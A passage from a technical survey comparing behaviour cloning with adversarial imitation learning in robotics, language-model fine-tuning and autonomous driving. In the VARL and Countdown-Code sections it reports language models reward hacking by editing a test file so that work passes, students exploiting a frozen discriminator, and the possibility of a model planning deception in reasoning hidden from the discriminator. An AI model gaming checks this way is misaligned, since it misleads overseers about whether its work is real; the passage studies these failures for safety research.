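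Hidden plans alone shouldn't make BC fail. If the state is complete, a one-step policy that takes each action as often as the demonstrator does in that state has the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator, and this is the policy BC targets with unlimited data. BC more likely fails because a real network fits this policy imperfectly and small errors have large effects in these tasks. *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical support for chunking as a defence against the exponential error growth that can occur with continuous actions.

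Giving the policy past states as well could help when the current state doesn't reveal the plan. In Park and Levine's test, adding the last 24 states improved the policy's fit to the demonstrations but worsened its performance. Causal confusion could explain this, since the policy can recover its previous action from the history. But a larger input also makes the policy more likely to encounter inputs unlike those in the demonstrations, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

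### When a larger dataset does slightly worse

Park and Levine also trained clones on fixed datasets of different sizes. On a one-block task, 10,000 episodes gave slightly better results than 50,000, and on a task with a drawer and a window, 10,000 did slightly better than 30,000. The differences were statistically significant, and each result is the average over four independently generated datasets.

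The same script generated both dataset sizes, so the effect can't come from differences in the kind of data collected, which is how earlier reports in driving and robotics had explained it. A lack of network capacity doesn't explain it either, since it persisted in a network four times larger, with 540 million parameters. The choice of loss doesn't fully explain it, because the squared error of the actions tracked performance better than the training loss did but still didn't predict the reversal.

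The remaining hypothesis is that overfitting helps. A clone that has nearly memorised its data may follow the closest demonstration and so stay near familiar states. *Demystifying diffusion policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that diffusion policies work similarly, by looking up the nearest training image and replaying its actions. Park and Levine leave the overfitting hypothesis open.

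Their last test supports the idea that success depends on behaviour in unfamiliar states. They rescaled some inputs, for example by multiplying position coordinates by 10, which doesn't change the information they contain. With unlimited data, clones trained on the different scalings had almost identical training and validation errors but quite different success rates. A clone's error in the states it reached itself predicted success better.

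These results show that lack of data isn't the only reason BC fails, at least for one-step policies on these tasks. They don't show that BC needs practice or a discriminator, because chunking fixed most of the problem without either. Park and Levine tested no adversarial method, and scripted demonstrations only approximate human ones.

### Recognising the expert by the furniture

BC learns the wrong thing from features that correlate with the expert's action, whereas a discriminator can do so from any feature that marks a recording as the expert's, even one unrelated to the task.

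In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) tested how extra objects affect BC and GAIL, using a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red block. They collected 100 human demonstrations for each task, and the policy earned one point for every step on which the block was lifted, up to 200. A second version of the task added a blue and a green block to the table. BC did about as well with the extra blocks as without them, while the score for a version of GAIL fell from about 165 to about 30.

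The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations, so it classified any other arrangement as the learner's, however well the learner lifted the blocks. If the discriminator's output D is close to 0 on everything the learner does, the reward −log(1 − D) is also close to 0 everywhere and gives the policy nothing to learn from. The problem gets worse as the learner improves, because its movements become harder to tell from the expert's while the starting positions still identify it.

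Two checks support this diagnosis. Żołna and colleagues used the discriminator to score 25 demonstrations it had not been trained on. The scores were below 0.5, which classified these demonstrations as the learner's, while scores for the training demonstrations approached 1. They also started the learner's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, so that these positions no longer distinguished the learner's episodes from the demonstrations, and GAIL performed much better.

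General restraints can't solve this, because the discriminator needs to locate the red block to judge the lifting. Żołna and colleagues instead used the first ten frames of each episode, when almost nothing related to the task has happened, so anything that separates expert from learner must be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator could classify these frames with at least 50% accuracy, training pushed it to unlearn the difference. This method, TRAIL, scored about 180 points with the extra blocks, but only about 10 without random image distortion.

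The choice of frames is an assumption about the task. If the expert's first movement mattered, this penalty would train the discriminator not to use it.

The irrelevant feature can also be the robot's appearance. When Żołna and colleagues changed the gripper's colour between the demonstrations and the learner's practice, as wear might on a real robot, GAIL again did worse. *SeMAIL* (2023) reports a similar failure with video backgrounds. A discriminator using the whole image scored the learner near 0, while one using only task-related features scored it near 0.5.

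A policy can improve even when the discriminator has learned nothing about the task. Żołna and colleagues trained policies on a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame. On the simple lifting task, these policies still earned about half as much reward as TRAIL, presumably because the replay buffer included the demonstrations. They learned nothing useful on the task with the extra blocks.

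### Rewards for staying or leaving

GAIL's reward can also mislead a learner even when the discriminator is perfect. The usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and most implementations implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. A learner can therefore earn more reward by prolonging the episode.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show this with a three-state problem, which works equally well as a parking task. The expert approaches the space and parks, which ends the episode. The learner approaches, backs away, approaches again and then parks. Each action's share of the total gives the best discriminator's output:

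| Action | Expert's share | Learner's share | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Back away | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Park | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

With a discount of 0.99 per step, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The learner's route earns

$$0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 = 2.44.$$

The discriminator correctly gives "back away" no reward, but backing away lets the learner approach again and collect the reward for approaching a second time. Retraining the discriminator doesn't solve this. If the learner matched the expert exactly, D would be 0.5 for approaching and parking, so the direct route would earn 1.38 and the route that backs away would earn 2.05. The expert's policy would be stable only with a discount factor below about 0.62, far lower than the values that work well in practice.

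The reward log D has the opposite bias, because it is never positive. Suppose a walking robot matches its expert, so D is 0.5 and each step earns −0.69. Over a long episode the discounted total is about −69. Falling over might earn −4.6 once, for D = 0.01, and then nothing more, so falling gives a higher return. The log ratio, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. But early in training the discriminator can easily distinguish the learner from the expert, which makes most rewards negative, so ending the episode early can again increase the return.

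The bias can also make GAIL look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69 for every step the robot stays up. On Hopper, a policy trained on this reward scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than BC, without using any demonstrations. Some of GAIL's success on tasks where a fall ends the episode may therefore come from the sign of its reward. The sign can't explain all of GAIL's success, because GAIL also matched the expert on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

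The same −log(1 − D) reward does harm when finishing quickly matters. A learner trained with it failed completely at two simulated-arm tasks, reaching a block and pushing one block next to another, despite having 600 full human demonstrations.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by treating "finished" as a state with its own learned reward, instead of assuming that its value is zero. In the parking task, a learner that matches the expert then continues to receive 0.69 on every step after parking. Parking directly gives a discounted total of 69.3, and backing away once reduces it to 68.6, so the learner no longer gains from the detour. With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

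### A discriminator without practice

A discriminator can also be useful offline. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022) applies one to the common situation where engineers have a small set of expert demonstrations and a large set of mixed quality. Cloning both sets copies the bad driving in the large set, while cloning only the expert set leaves the large set's good driving unused.

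The method trains a discriminator to tell the two sets apart and uses its output to weight each state-action pair in BC. Unlike in GAIL, the second class comes from a fixed dataset rather than the learner's own rollouts.

An ordinary classifier would learn to reject the whole mixed set, including its good examples. The method corrects for this with *positive-unlabelled learning*, which treats the mixed set as unlabelled instead of bad. Let η be the fraction of it that is expert-quality, and let $\rho_E$ and $\rho_O$ be a pair's shares of the expert and mixed sets. The discriminator minimises

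$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log D] + \mathbb{E}_O[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-D)],$$

and its best output is $D = \eta\rho_E/\rho_O$. If η is 0.2 and a pair makes up 6% of the expert set and 3% of the mixed set, D is 0.2 × 0.06/0.03 = 0.4. In other words, about 40% of that pair's appearances in the mixed set are expert-quality. The full method also gives the discriminator the policy's log-probability of the action, so the two networks inform each other during training.

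The cloning loss then weights each pair from the mixed set by 1/(1 − D), with D restricted to between 0.1 and 0.9. A pair that looks like the expert's gets a weight of up to 10, and one that doesn't still gets at least 1.11. If only one pair in twenty is good, the bad pairs have about twice the total weight of the good ones, even with a perfect discriminator. The separate weight on the expert set has to make up for this.

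The paper reports higher returns and faster training than its baselines, but later work points out two weaknesses in this kind of weighting. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that the discriminator's boundary becomes biased when the expert set is much smaller than the other dataset. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that resemblance to the expert is the wrong criterion, because a good action in a state the expert never visited gets a low weight. It proposes weighting actions by how much they would improve on the current policy.

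### Which failures practice cures

Practice can correct errors that lead the learner to unfamiliar states, such as those caused by causal confusion, but not errors in the demonstrations themselves. Sorting a mixed-quality set before training should therefore help GAIL as well as BC.

Memorising block positions is a fault of the discriminator, so a weighted clone could also suffer from it if the expert and mixed sets came from different rooms. The damage would be smaller, because the policy would still copy recorded actions, only with the wrong weights, whereas in GAIL the faulty score is the whole reward. The parking detour requires both a learned reward and a learner that can lengthen its own episodes to collect more of it. DAgger avoids both faults because it has no learned reward.

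Engineers who use a discriminator can run two of these experiments as routine tests. They can score demonstrations that the discriminator hasn't trained on, and if the scores are close to the learner's, the discriminator has probably memorised the ones it trained on. They can also train one policy with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5. If that policy does nearly as well as the adversarial one, the demonstrations have contributed little.

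## Language models: supervised fine-tuning compared with a learned discriminator

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the demonstrations are responses that a person or a stronger model wrote. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to predict each token of those responses from the text before it. SFT is BC, with the same log-likelihood objective as for the lane-keeping car.

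The environment is much simpler than a road. After the model chooses a token, the next state is the old text with that token on the end. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process with known, deterministic transitions, in which only the reward is missing. Practice therefore means sampling responses, which costs computation but no robot time, and a bad response does no harm if nobody acts on it. (A model that runs code or calls other programs leaves this simple setting, because their output also enters the text.)

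This removes much of the extra work of AIL, but also weakens one of its benefits. In the three-state lane example, AIL learns to steer back from the edge because steering back leads to a state in the log. A language model can't go back in this way because a wrong token stays in the text, so no later state exactly matches the expert's response. The model can write "that was wrong" and carry on sensibly, but the discriminator then has to score a text that no expert wrote.

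SFT also has strong theoretical support. The token log-probabilities sum to the log-probability of the whole response, so Foster and colleagues' result applies, and BC's loss grows at most linearly with the horizon if the model can represent the expert. The recent adversarial methods mostly address situations where this result is less helpful, such as when the teacher is much larger than the student or the demonstrations leave out the reasoning behind an answer.

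### The text GANs of the late 2010s

Early attempts at adversarial training on text used GANs, which paired a generator that wrote sentences with a discriminator that learned to recognise them as generated. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) compared several of these GANs with plain likelihood training, which uses the same objective as SFT, and likelihood training consistently performed better.

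The comparison measured diversity as well as quality, because a generator that repeats the same ten good sentences scores well on quality alone. Lowering a likelihood-trained model's sampling *temperature* can also raise quality while reducing diversity, because it makes likely tokens even likelier. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, halving the temperature changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. At a reduced temperature, the likelihood-trained model produced better samples than the GANs, with only one-sixth as many tuning trials.

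Current methods start from a model that already writes fluently, so it doesn't need to learn grammar from the discriminator. But the old result is still a useful warning, because changing the sampling temperature takes far less compute than training a second network.

### Self-play without a separate discriminator

*Self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same dataset as SFT:

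1. The current model writes its own response to each prompt in the dataset.
2. Training makes the dataset's response more likely, relative to the current model, and the model's own response less likely.
3. The resulting model replaces the current one, and the cycle repeats.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that this is AIL with the discriminator built into the policy, much as in ASAF. Suppose a policy maximises a reward r but pays a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the previous model $\pi^k$. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi^k e^{r/\beta}$. Running this backwards gives a reward for any policy π, up to a constant for each prompt:

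$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^k(y \mid x)},$$

where x is the prompt and y the whole response. Raising this reward on the dataset's responses and lowering it on the model's own trains a discriminator, and the same step produces the next policy.

SPIN puts no limit on the size of the reward. This can cause trouble when the model's own response is about as good as the dataset's, because training still pushes the two rewards apart. Li and colleagues' version, SPIF, instead pulls the reward towards 1/c on the dataset's responses and −1/c on the model's, where c is a constant. Without further constraints, the best reward for a response is

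$$r^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x) - \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_E(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)} = \frac{2D^*-1}{c},$$

where $D^*$ is the output of the best ordinary discriminator. At $D^* = 0.75$ and c = 2, the reward is 0.25, and it can never exceed 0.5. In training, the size of SPIN's gradients fell from around 10,000 to around 0.0001, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of chat responses. They tested them on four multiple-choice benchmarks covering science questions, general knowledge and common sense. Averaging their published scores gives:

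| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN, three rounds | SPIF, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN matches SFT here, while SPIF is ahead by 0.7 to 1.8 points, with the smallest gain on the largest model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SPIF leads SFT by more, scoring 88.6% against 85.7% with Qwen3-4B and 40.4% against 36.9% with Mistral-7B. Some of SPIF's gain could come from its three rounds of training, but SPIN also had three rounds, so the bounded reward probably matters too.

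When Li and colleagues ran SPIF for six rounds on Qwen3-4B, the average score levelled off after the third. They attribute this to the goal of imitating a dataset, which leaves nothing more to learn once the discriminator can't distinguish the model's outputs from the dataset.

### A teacher that returns only text

In *distillation*, a small student model learns from a larger teacher. If the teacher's token probabilities are available, the student can write its own text and use them to score every token. This method is called on-policy distillation, and Sriraman and colleagues proved that it can beat SFT when the expert is noisy. But proprietary models usually return only text, and *SODA* (2026) describes SFT on that text as the standard method in this case.

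Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use a discriminator to replace the missing probabilities. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), starts the discriminator as a copy of the student, with an extra output that gives each response a score s. The discriminator sees the teacher's response and the student's response to the same prompt, and minimises

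$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_{\text{teacher}}) - s(y_{\text{student}})\big),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5, for example, mean a probability of 0.82 that the first response is the teacher's. The student's own score is its reward. It learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely.

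The best possible score is the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. This is AIRL's log ratio, which corresponds to the reverse KL divergence, so it should favour imitating part of the teacher's behaviour well over covering all of it. Ye and colleagues saw this in a toy problem where a student limited to a single bell curve imitated a teacher with several peaks. SFT spread the student's curve across all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on those it could reach.

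The main test used GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 chat prompts to train five student models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. SFT and GAD both ran for three epochs, but GAD's first epoch was a warm-up that included SFT. GPT-4o then wrote reference answers to new prompts and scored each model's answers against them.

On prompts from the same source, GAD scored between 0.5 and 1.6 points higher than SFT. On three other collections of prompts, SFT barely changed the scores of the three Qwen students (by −0.4 to +0.2 points on average), while GAD raised them by 1.5 to 1.9 points. In most of the comparisons judged by people, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

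The largest student scored 52.1 on the main test and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, but this more likely reflects the limits of the automatic score than a student that is better than its teacher. The SFT student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did but scored lower, which suggests that GAD learned something beyond the teacher's phrasing. A lower sampling temperature might still have given the SFT student some of the GAD student's tendency to concentrate on its best responses.

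GAD also depends on its warm-up, which trains both networks on the teacher's responses before the adversarial stage. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method scored 50.8 and SFT scored 49.2. GAD's score fell to 49.7 without the student's warm-up and to 49.0, below SFT, without the discriminator's. Ye and colleagues think the discriminator recognises an untrained student's responses too easily, which is the familiar problem of a discriminator too accurate to guide the policy.

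In their most useful experiment for judging safety, Ye and colleagues compared this discriminator with a frozen one. They trained a student by SFT, trained a discriminator against it for two epochs, and then froze the discriminator while the student learned from its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator by writing extremely long responses, of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no sign of this over thousands of steps. A language model can therefore exploit a discriminator quickly, and in this experiment continual retraining prevented it.

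Retraining the discriminator requires choosing which student responses to train it on. If it is trained only on recent ones, it may lose the ability to recognise patterns from earlier ones. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps old responses, paired with their prompts and the teacher's answers, to train the discriminator, but trains the student only on new ones. Its analysis shows that the reward depends explicitly on which responses the discriminator is trained on. Replay buffers raised the same problem in control tasks.

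### Learning to reason from finished answers

Many datasets contain good answers without the reasoning behind them. SFT can train a model to produce these answers directly, but training it to reason first is harder. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and this sum can't be computed because there are far too many chains.

AIL avoids this sum because the discriminator needs only the answer. The model can use any reasoning, and reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning that leads to answers the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method based on this idea, in which a single language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic reads this answer and the expert's, reasons about them, and predicts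 which is the expert's. Both roles are trained by reinforcement learning, with the critic earning a point when it is right and the policy earning one when the critic is wrong.

The critic can also declare a tie, which gives the policy and the critic each part of the point. Without this option, a critic comparing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy would be trained on a random reward of 0 or 1. If a tie is worth, say, half a point, the policy can receive a steady 0.5 for such answers. Cai and colleagues found that the tie option was crucial for performance.

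They tested RARO with Qwen2.5 models on three tasks:

- **Countdown**, in which the model combines four whole numbers to make 24. With 1.5 billion parameters, RARO's accuracy was 13.7 percentage points above the baselines.
- **DeepMath**, a set of general mathematics problems. With 7 billion parameters, the lead was 8.2 points.
- **Poetry**, where GPT-5 compared each poem with the expert's. With 7 billion parameters, the win rate was 19.1 points higher.

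The baselines had no verifier either. They included SFT on the answers, SFT on the answers with explanations added by the model, and three rounds of training on preference pairs with the expert's answer marked as better. The margins are therefore over this group, not specifically over SFT.

On Countdown, RARO performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning that used a program to check answers. Countdown is the easiest case for a critic because checking whether a given combination of four numbers makes 24 takes far less work than finding one that does. On DeepMath, checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. However, the critic sees the expert's answer next to the policy's, which is easier than judging an answer alone.

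### VARL: a verifier multiplied by a discriminator

Programmers can check many properties of a text automatically, such as whether code passes its tests, but the check usually covers only part of what they want. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, therefore use a discriminator as an addition to the verifier and not as a replacement. (Robotics researchers combine a task reward with a discriminator in the same way, under the name of motion priors.) Their method, VARL, gives a response y to a prompt x the reward

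$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{y passes the verifier}] \cdot D(\phi(y), x).$$

The first factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. D is the probability that the response came from the demonstrations, and φ selects which features of the response the discriminator takes as input. If a complete rewrite of a program passes its tests but looks so unlike a human fix that D is 0.1, it gets a reward of 0.1. A small patch that also passes might get 0.6, and a small patch that fails gets 0, however human it looks.

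D is a suitable second factor because it always lies between 0 and 1. With the log ratio, log D − log(1 − D), a correct response with D = 0.25 would receive −1.10 and a wrong one 0, so training would favour the wrong response. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), avoids this but has no upper limit, so one response with D close to 1 could dominate an update. Using D corresponds to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. SPIF minimises the same divergence up to a constant, because its optimal reward is also a linear function of D.

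Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks:

| Task | Model | Demonstrations | Verifier | Features the discriminator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22,000 human fixes | Unit tests | The fixed code, without the reasoning |
| Story writing | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25,000 human stories from Reddit | A language model prefers the story to a human one | A short description of plot, characters, coherence, style and originality |
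| Countdown-Code | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15,000 solutions by o4-mini, a tenth of which cheat | A test file that the model can edit | The solution file and test file, without the reasoning |

On bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and its edits closely matched human edits in size. Training on the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. The model trained with SFT made small edits and often left the bug in place.

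On **story writing**, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was the judge during training, and GPT-5.5, a stronger model, did the final evaluation with a different prompt. Training only on the judge's preference gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, which was rare under every other method. SFT lowered the win rate because its stories lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops. Damani and colleagues attribute these failures to compounding error.

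On Countdown-Code, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The model receives a solution file to complete and a test file to return unchanged. The training reward comes from running the test on the solution, so a model can earn the reward by editing the test. Training on this reward alone led the model to edit the test instead of doing the arithmetic. VARL's accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained with an untouched test file.

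### What the discriminator doesn't learn by itself

To separate the two factors, Damani and colleagues also trained models on the discriminator's score alone. In bug fixing, these models kept their edits small but didn't become more accurate. On stories, they stayed close to the human style but improved the win rate only slightly. On Countdown-Code, they rarely cheated but didn't get much better at the arithmetic.

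A discriminator can easily learn edit size, which is visible in every human fix, but it can recognise correctness only if it can work out what the code does. If the discriminator had learned to recognise correct code, its score would have acted as a verifier and accuracy would have risen.

RARO seems to contradict this, because training with its critic taught a model arithmetic from demonstrations alone. But that critic reasons before it answers and compares the response with the expert's answer, whereas VARL's discriminator reads a single response and outputs a probability. These differences could explain the conflicting results, although neither set of experiments tests them directly. For now, engineers who have a reliable verifier should use it for correctness and use the discriminator only for style.

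The discriminator's input features also determine what the policy learns from it. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator full stories instead of short descriptions, it relied heavily on length. The policy changed the length of its stories, the discriminator adjusted, and story length swung widely during training. This resembles the discriminator that recognised demonstrations by where the blocks started. Short descriptions remove the length clue, but somebody has to decide what they should contain.

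### Testing the safety reading

The Countdown-Code result is the most interesting for safety. After SFT followed by training on the flawed verifier, the model cheated in more than 96% of responses, compared with 1% for VARL. Damani and colleagues also tried the usual safeguard, a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model, at two strengths, but the model still cheated in at least 96% of responses with either. They suggest that a cheating response can reuse most of the SFT model's phrases, so it barely increases a penalty summed over tokens. A stronger penalty might have worked, though it would probably have reduced accuracy.

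However, the task is very simple. Cheating means changing a test file that should stay the same, and the discriminator receives that file. A one-line program that compares the returned file with the original would catch every such edit without any training. The experiment shows that a discriminator can learn this rule from examples, but it doesn't include cheating that nobody can write a rule for, where a discriminator would be more valuable.

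Multiplying the two factors was important too. Suppose a cheating response passes the test with D = 0.02, an honest failure has D = 0.5, and an honest success also has D = 0.5:

| Response | Product of the two | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and passes | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Honest but fails | 0 | 0.50 |
| Honest and passes | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A model that can't solve the problem gains a lot by cheating under the sum, but almost nothing under the product. In the experiment, the product worked substantially better than the sum on this task and about equally well on bug fixing.

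The 1% figure is also lower than matching the demonstrations can explain. A tenth of the demonstrations cheat, so cheating is partly expert behaviour. If the discriminator could see only whether a response cheats, its best outputs would be:

| Share of the model's passing responses that cheat | D for cheating | D for honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
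| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

This accounts well for the brief increase in cheating around step 30 and its quick fall back to near zero. Damani and colleagues attribute the fall to the discriminator learning to recognise cheating once it was common. But when cheating is below 10%, a perfect discriminator of this kind would reward it more than honest work. The model may have stayed at 1% because its way of cheating looked different from o4-mini's, or because it had stopped trying to cheat, which left training nothing to reinforce. Either way, engineers can't rely on a discriminator to remove bad behaviour that the demonstrations contain.

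The discriminator also puts no direct pressure on the model's reasoning, because φ removes it. A model could plan in its reasoning to deceive the user without losing any reward, provided that the final files looked normal. Similarly, in story writing, the discriminator wouldn't penalise a fault that the short description omits. Hiding the reasoning from the discriminator may have an advantage, though, since training then doesn't directly reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.

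A policy could also learn to exploit the discriminator, as the student in the frozen-discriminator experiment did. VARL has several defences against this and against unstable training:

- The discriminator trains for 20 steps before the policy starts.
- It sees only model responses that pass the verifier, so it can't score well just by recognising wrong answers.
- Half of its model responses are recent, and the other half are a random sample from the whole run, so old tricks stay recognisable.
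- It stops updating while its accuracy on the latest responses is at or above 80%, so it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy.

These defences worked in the experiment, but it lasted only about 117 steps (one pass through 15,000 prompts, at 128 per step). Ye and colleagues' student needed about 300 steps to exploit even a frozen discriminator. Damani and colleagues say that their results don't imply VARL will always prevent reward hacking, and that they reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it.

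Rare cheating would be harder to stop than the common cheating in this test. A discriminator batch contains 512 model responses, so a trick that appears in one response in a thousand turns up in only about 40% of batches, usually just once. The discriminator may not learn to recognise the trick until it becomes more frequent. That delay is harmless in an arithmetic exercise, where the policy can cheat for a few steps and then unlearn the trick, but it is much less acceptable when a single instance does damage, for example if the model runs commands on a live server during training.

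## Driving, robots and the safety reasons for choosing a discriminator

A single bad decision by a car or a robot can do damage, so safety matters more when choosing a training method for them than for a model that writes stories. Supporters of AIL argue that practice against a discriminator teaches a policy to recover from its mistakes, and that a learned reward avoids the loopholes in hand-written ones. Researchers have also modified GAIL to make severe failures rarer. But the practice can be dangerous, and BC avoids that risk because it trains without practice.

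### Collisions and leaving the road

*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) compared BC and GAIL on simulated highways. The demonstrations came from NGSIM, a public dataset with 45 minutes of real traffic on each of two California highways. Each policy set one car's acceleration and turn rate ten times a second, while the other cars mostly replayed their recorded paths. Kuefler and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on each of 1,000 ten-second scenes.

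A BC policy predicted the car's position best for about the first two seconds, and then its errors accumulated. GAIL had considerably fewer collisions and spent less time off the road. Only GAIL and a hand-coded controller could stay on the road for long stretches. On straight roads, however, GAIL kept alternating between small left and right turns. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports the same ranking.

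Two details of the setup probably helped GAIL. An episode ended early if the car crashed, left the road or reversed, so, as on Hopper, GAIL's never-negative reward favoured survival, here staying on the road, even if the discriminator had learned nothing. Three of the 51 inputs were also warning flags for those events. The flags were almost always off in recorded driving, so a discriminator could easily learn that a flag was on only when the learner was driving. BC got the same inputs but had almost no examples of what to do when a flag was on. The setup is close to the one in Xu and colleagues' proof, where bad states are easy to recognise.

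The collision counts also depend on the simulated traffic. The hand-coded controller should never have collided, but it collided about as often as the better GAIL policy. Kuefler and colleagues suggest that the replayed cars didn't react fully to the car under test.

The largest comparison comes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, collected ten million ten-second recordings in San Francisco, covering more than 100,000 miles, and used 80% of them for training. Their method, model-based GAIL (MGAIL), uses a differentiable simulator in which the car's next state is its current state plus the action. The gradient of the discriminator's output can therefore pass back to earlier actions. If the car leaves the road in the eighth second, training can directly adjust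 the steering in the sixth, without the noisy trial and error of ordinary reinforcement learning.

The main policies also received the route to follow. The table lists the percentage of ten-second test segments in which each one collided or left the road:

| Policy | Recorded route: collision | Recorded route: off-road | New route: collision | New route: off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 4.60 | 0.75 | 11.09 | 4.87 |
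| MGAIL | 1.20 | 0.77 | 4.78 | 3.16 |
| MGAIL with a BC loss | 0.77 | 0.37 | 4.41 | 1.60 |
| Recorded expert | 0.05 | 0.26 | – | – |

On recorded routes, adversarial training alone reduced collisions by about three quarters but did not change how often the car left the road. On new routes it reduced both. The best policy combined the adversarial loss with a loss for copying the recorded actions, with twice as much weight on the adversarial one, so copying was still useful even with practice and a discriminator.

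Bronstein and colleagues report that their best policy reached 99.6% of the expert's success rate on recorded routes. That rate counts failures to follow the route as well as collisions. The policy failed to follow the route less often than the expert did, but it collided about fifteen times as often. It collided in 0.77% of ten-second segments, which amounts to nearly three collisions per hour of driving. Replayed traffic that doesn't react inflates this number, but the policy clearly isn't safe to use by itself. Bronstein and colleagues say any imitation model used for planning needs additional safeguards to enforce hard constraints such as avoiding collisions.

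The experiment doesn't separate the effect of training in the simulator from the effect of the discriminator. A comparison with a policy trained in the same simulator to stay close to the recorded path would have shown how much the discriminator contributes.

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, tested the opposite case, a discriminator without practice. They trained three models on recordings from intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, to predict a car's path over the next 20 steps. Two used BC, and the third had the same policy network as the simpler BC model, plus a discriminator that compared predicted paths with recorded ones. All three had errors below 0.08 metres on unaltered data.

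They then changed each input by up to 0.05 in whichever direction increased the error most. A single step added 1.0 to 1.5 metres to the average error, and repeated steps moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres. The discriminator helped slightly at some intersections under the single-step attack, but not consistently. The models ran in real time on an Audi Q8 but never controlled the car, so the test couldn't measure collisions or recovery. Resisting altered inputs differs from recovering after a mistake, but the result gives no reason to expect a discriminator to make a driving policy more robust when the policy doesn't practise driving during training.

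### Learning how to walk from a dog

For legged robots, the safety problem often comes from the hand-written reward. If engineers reward only forward speed, the simulated robot may learn violent movements that would fail on real hardware. Engineers usually add penalties for problems such as jerky joints or an uneven gait. But each penalty needs tuning, and *PALo* (2025), a paper on four-legged robots, warns that policies can exploit loopholes in complicated rewards and produce unstable or unnatural movements.

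An *adversarial motion prior* replaces many of these penalties with a discriminator. *AMP* (2021) introduced the idea for animated characters. The discriminator learns to distinguish recorded movements from the character's own, and its output becomes a *style reward*. Engineers combine the style reward with a simple task reward, such as one for reaching a target speed.

*Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* (2023) gives the formulas for a robot. The discriminator takes two successive states, s and s′, and outputs a score d, which can be any number. Training pushes d towards 1 on recorded movements and towards −1 on the robot's, by minimising

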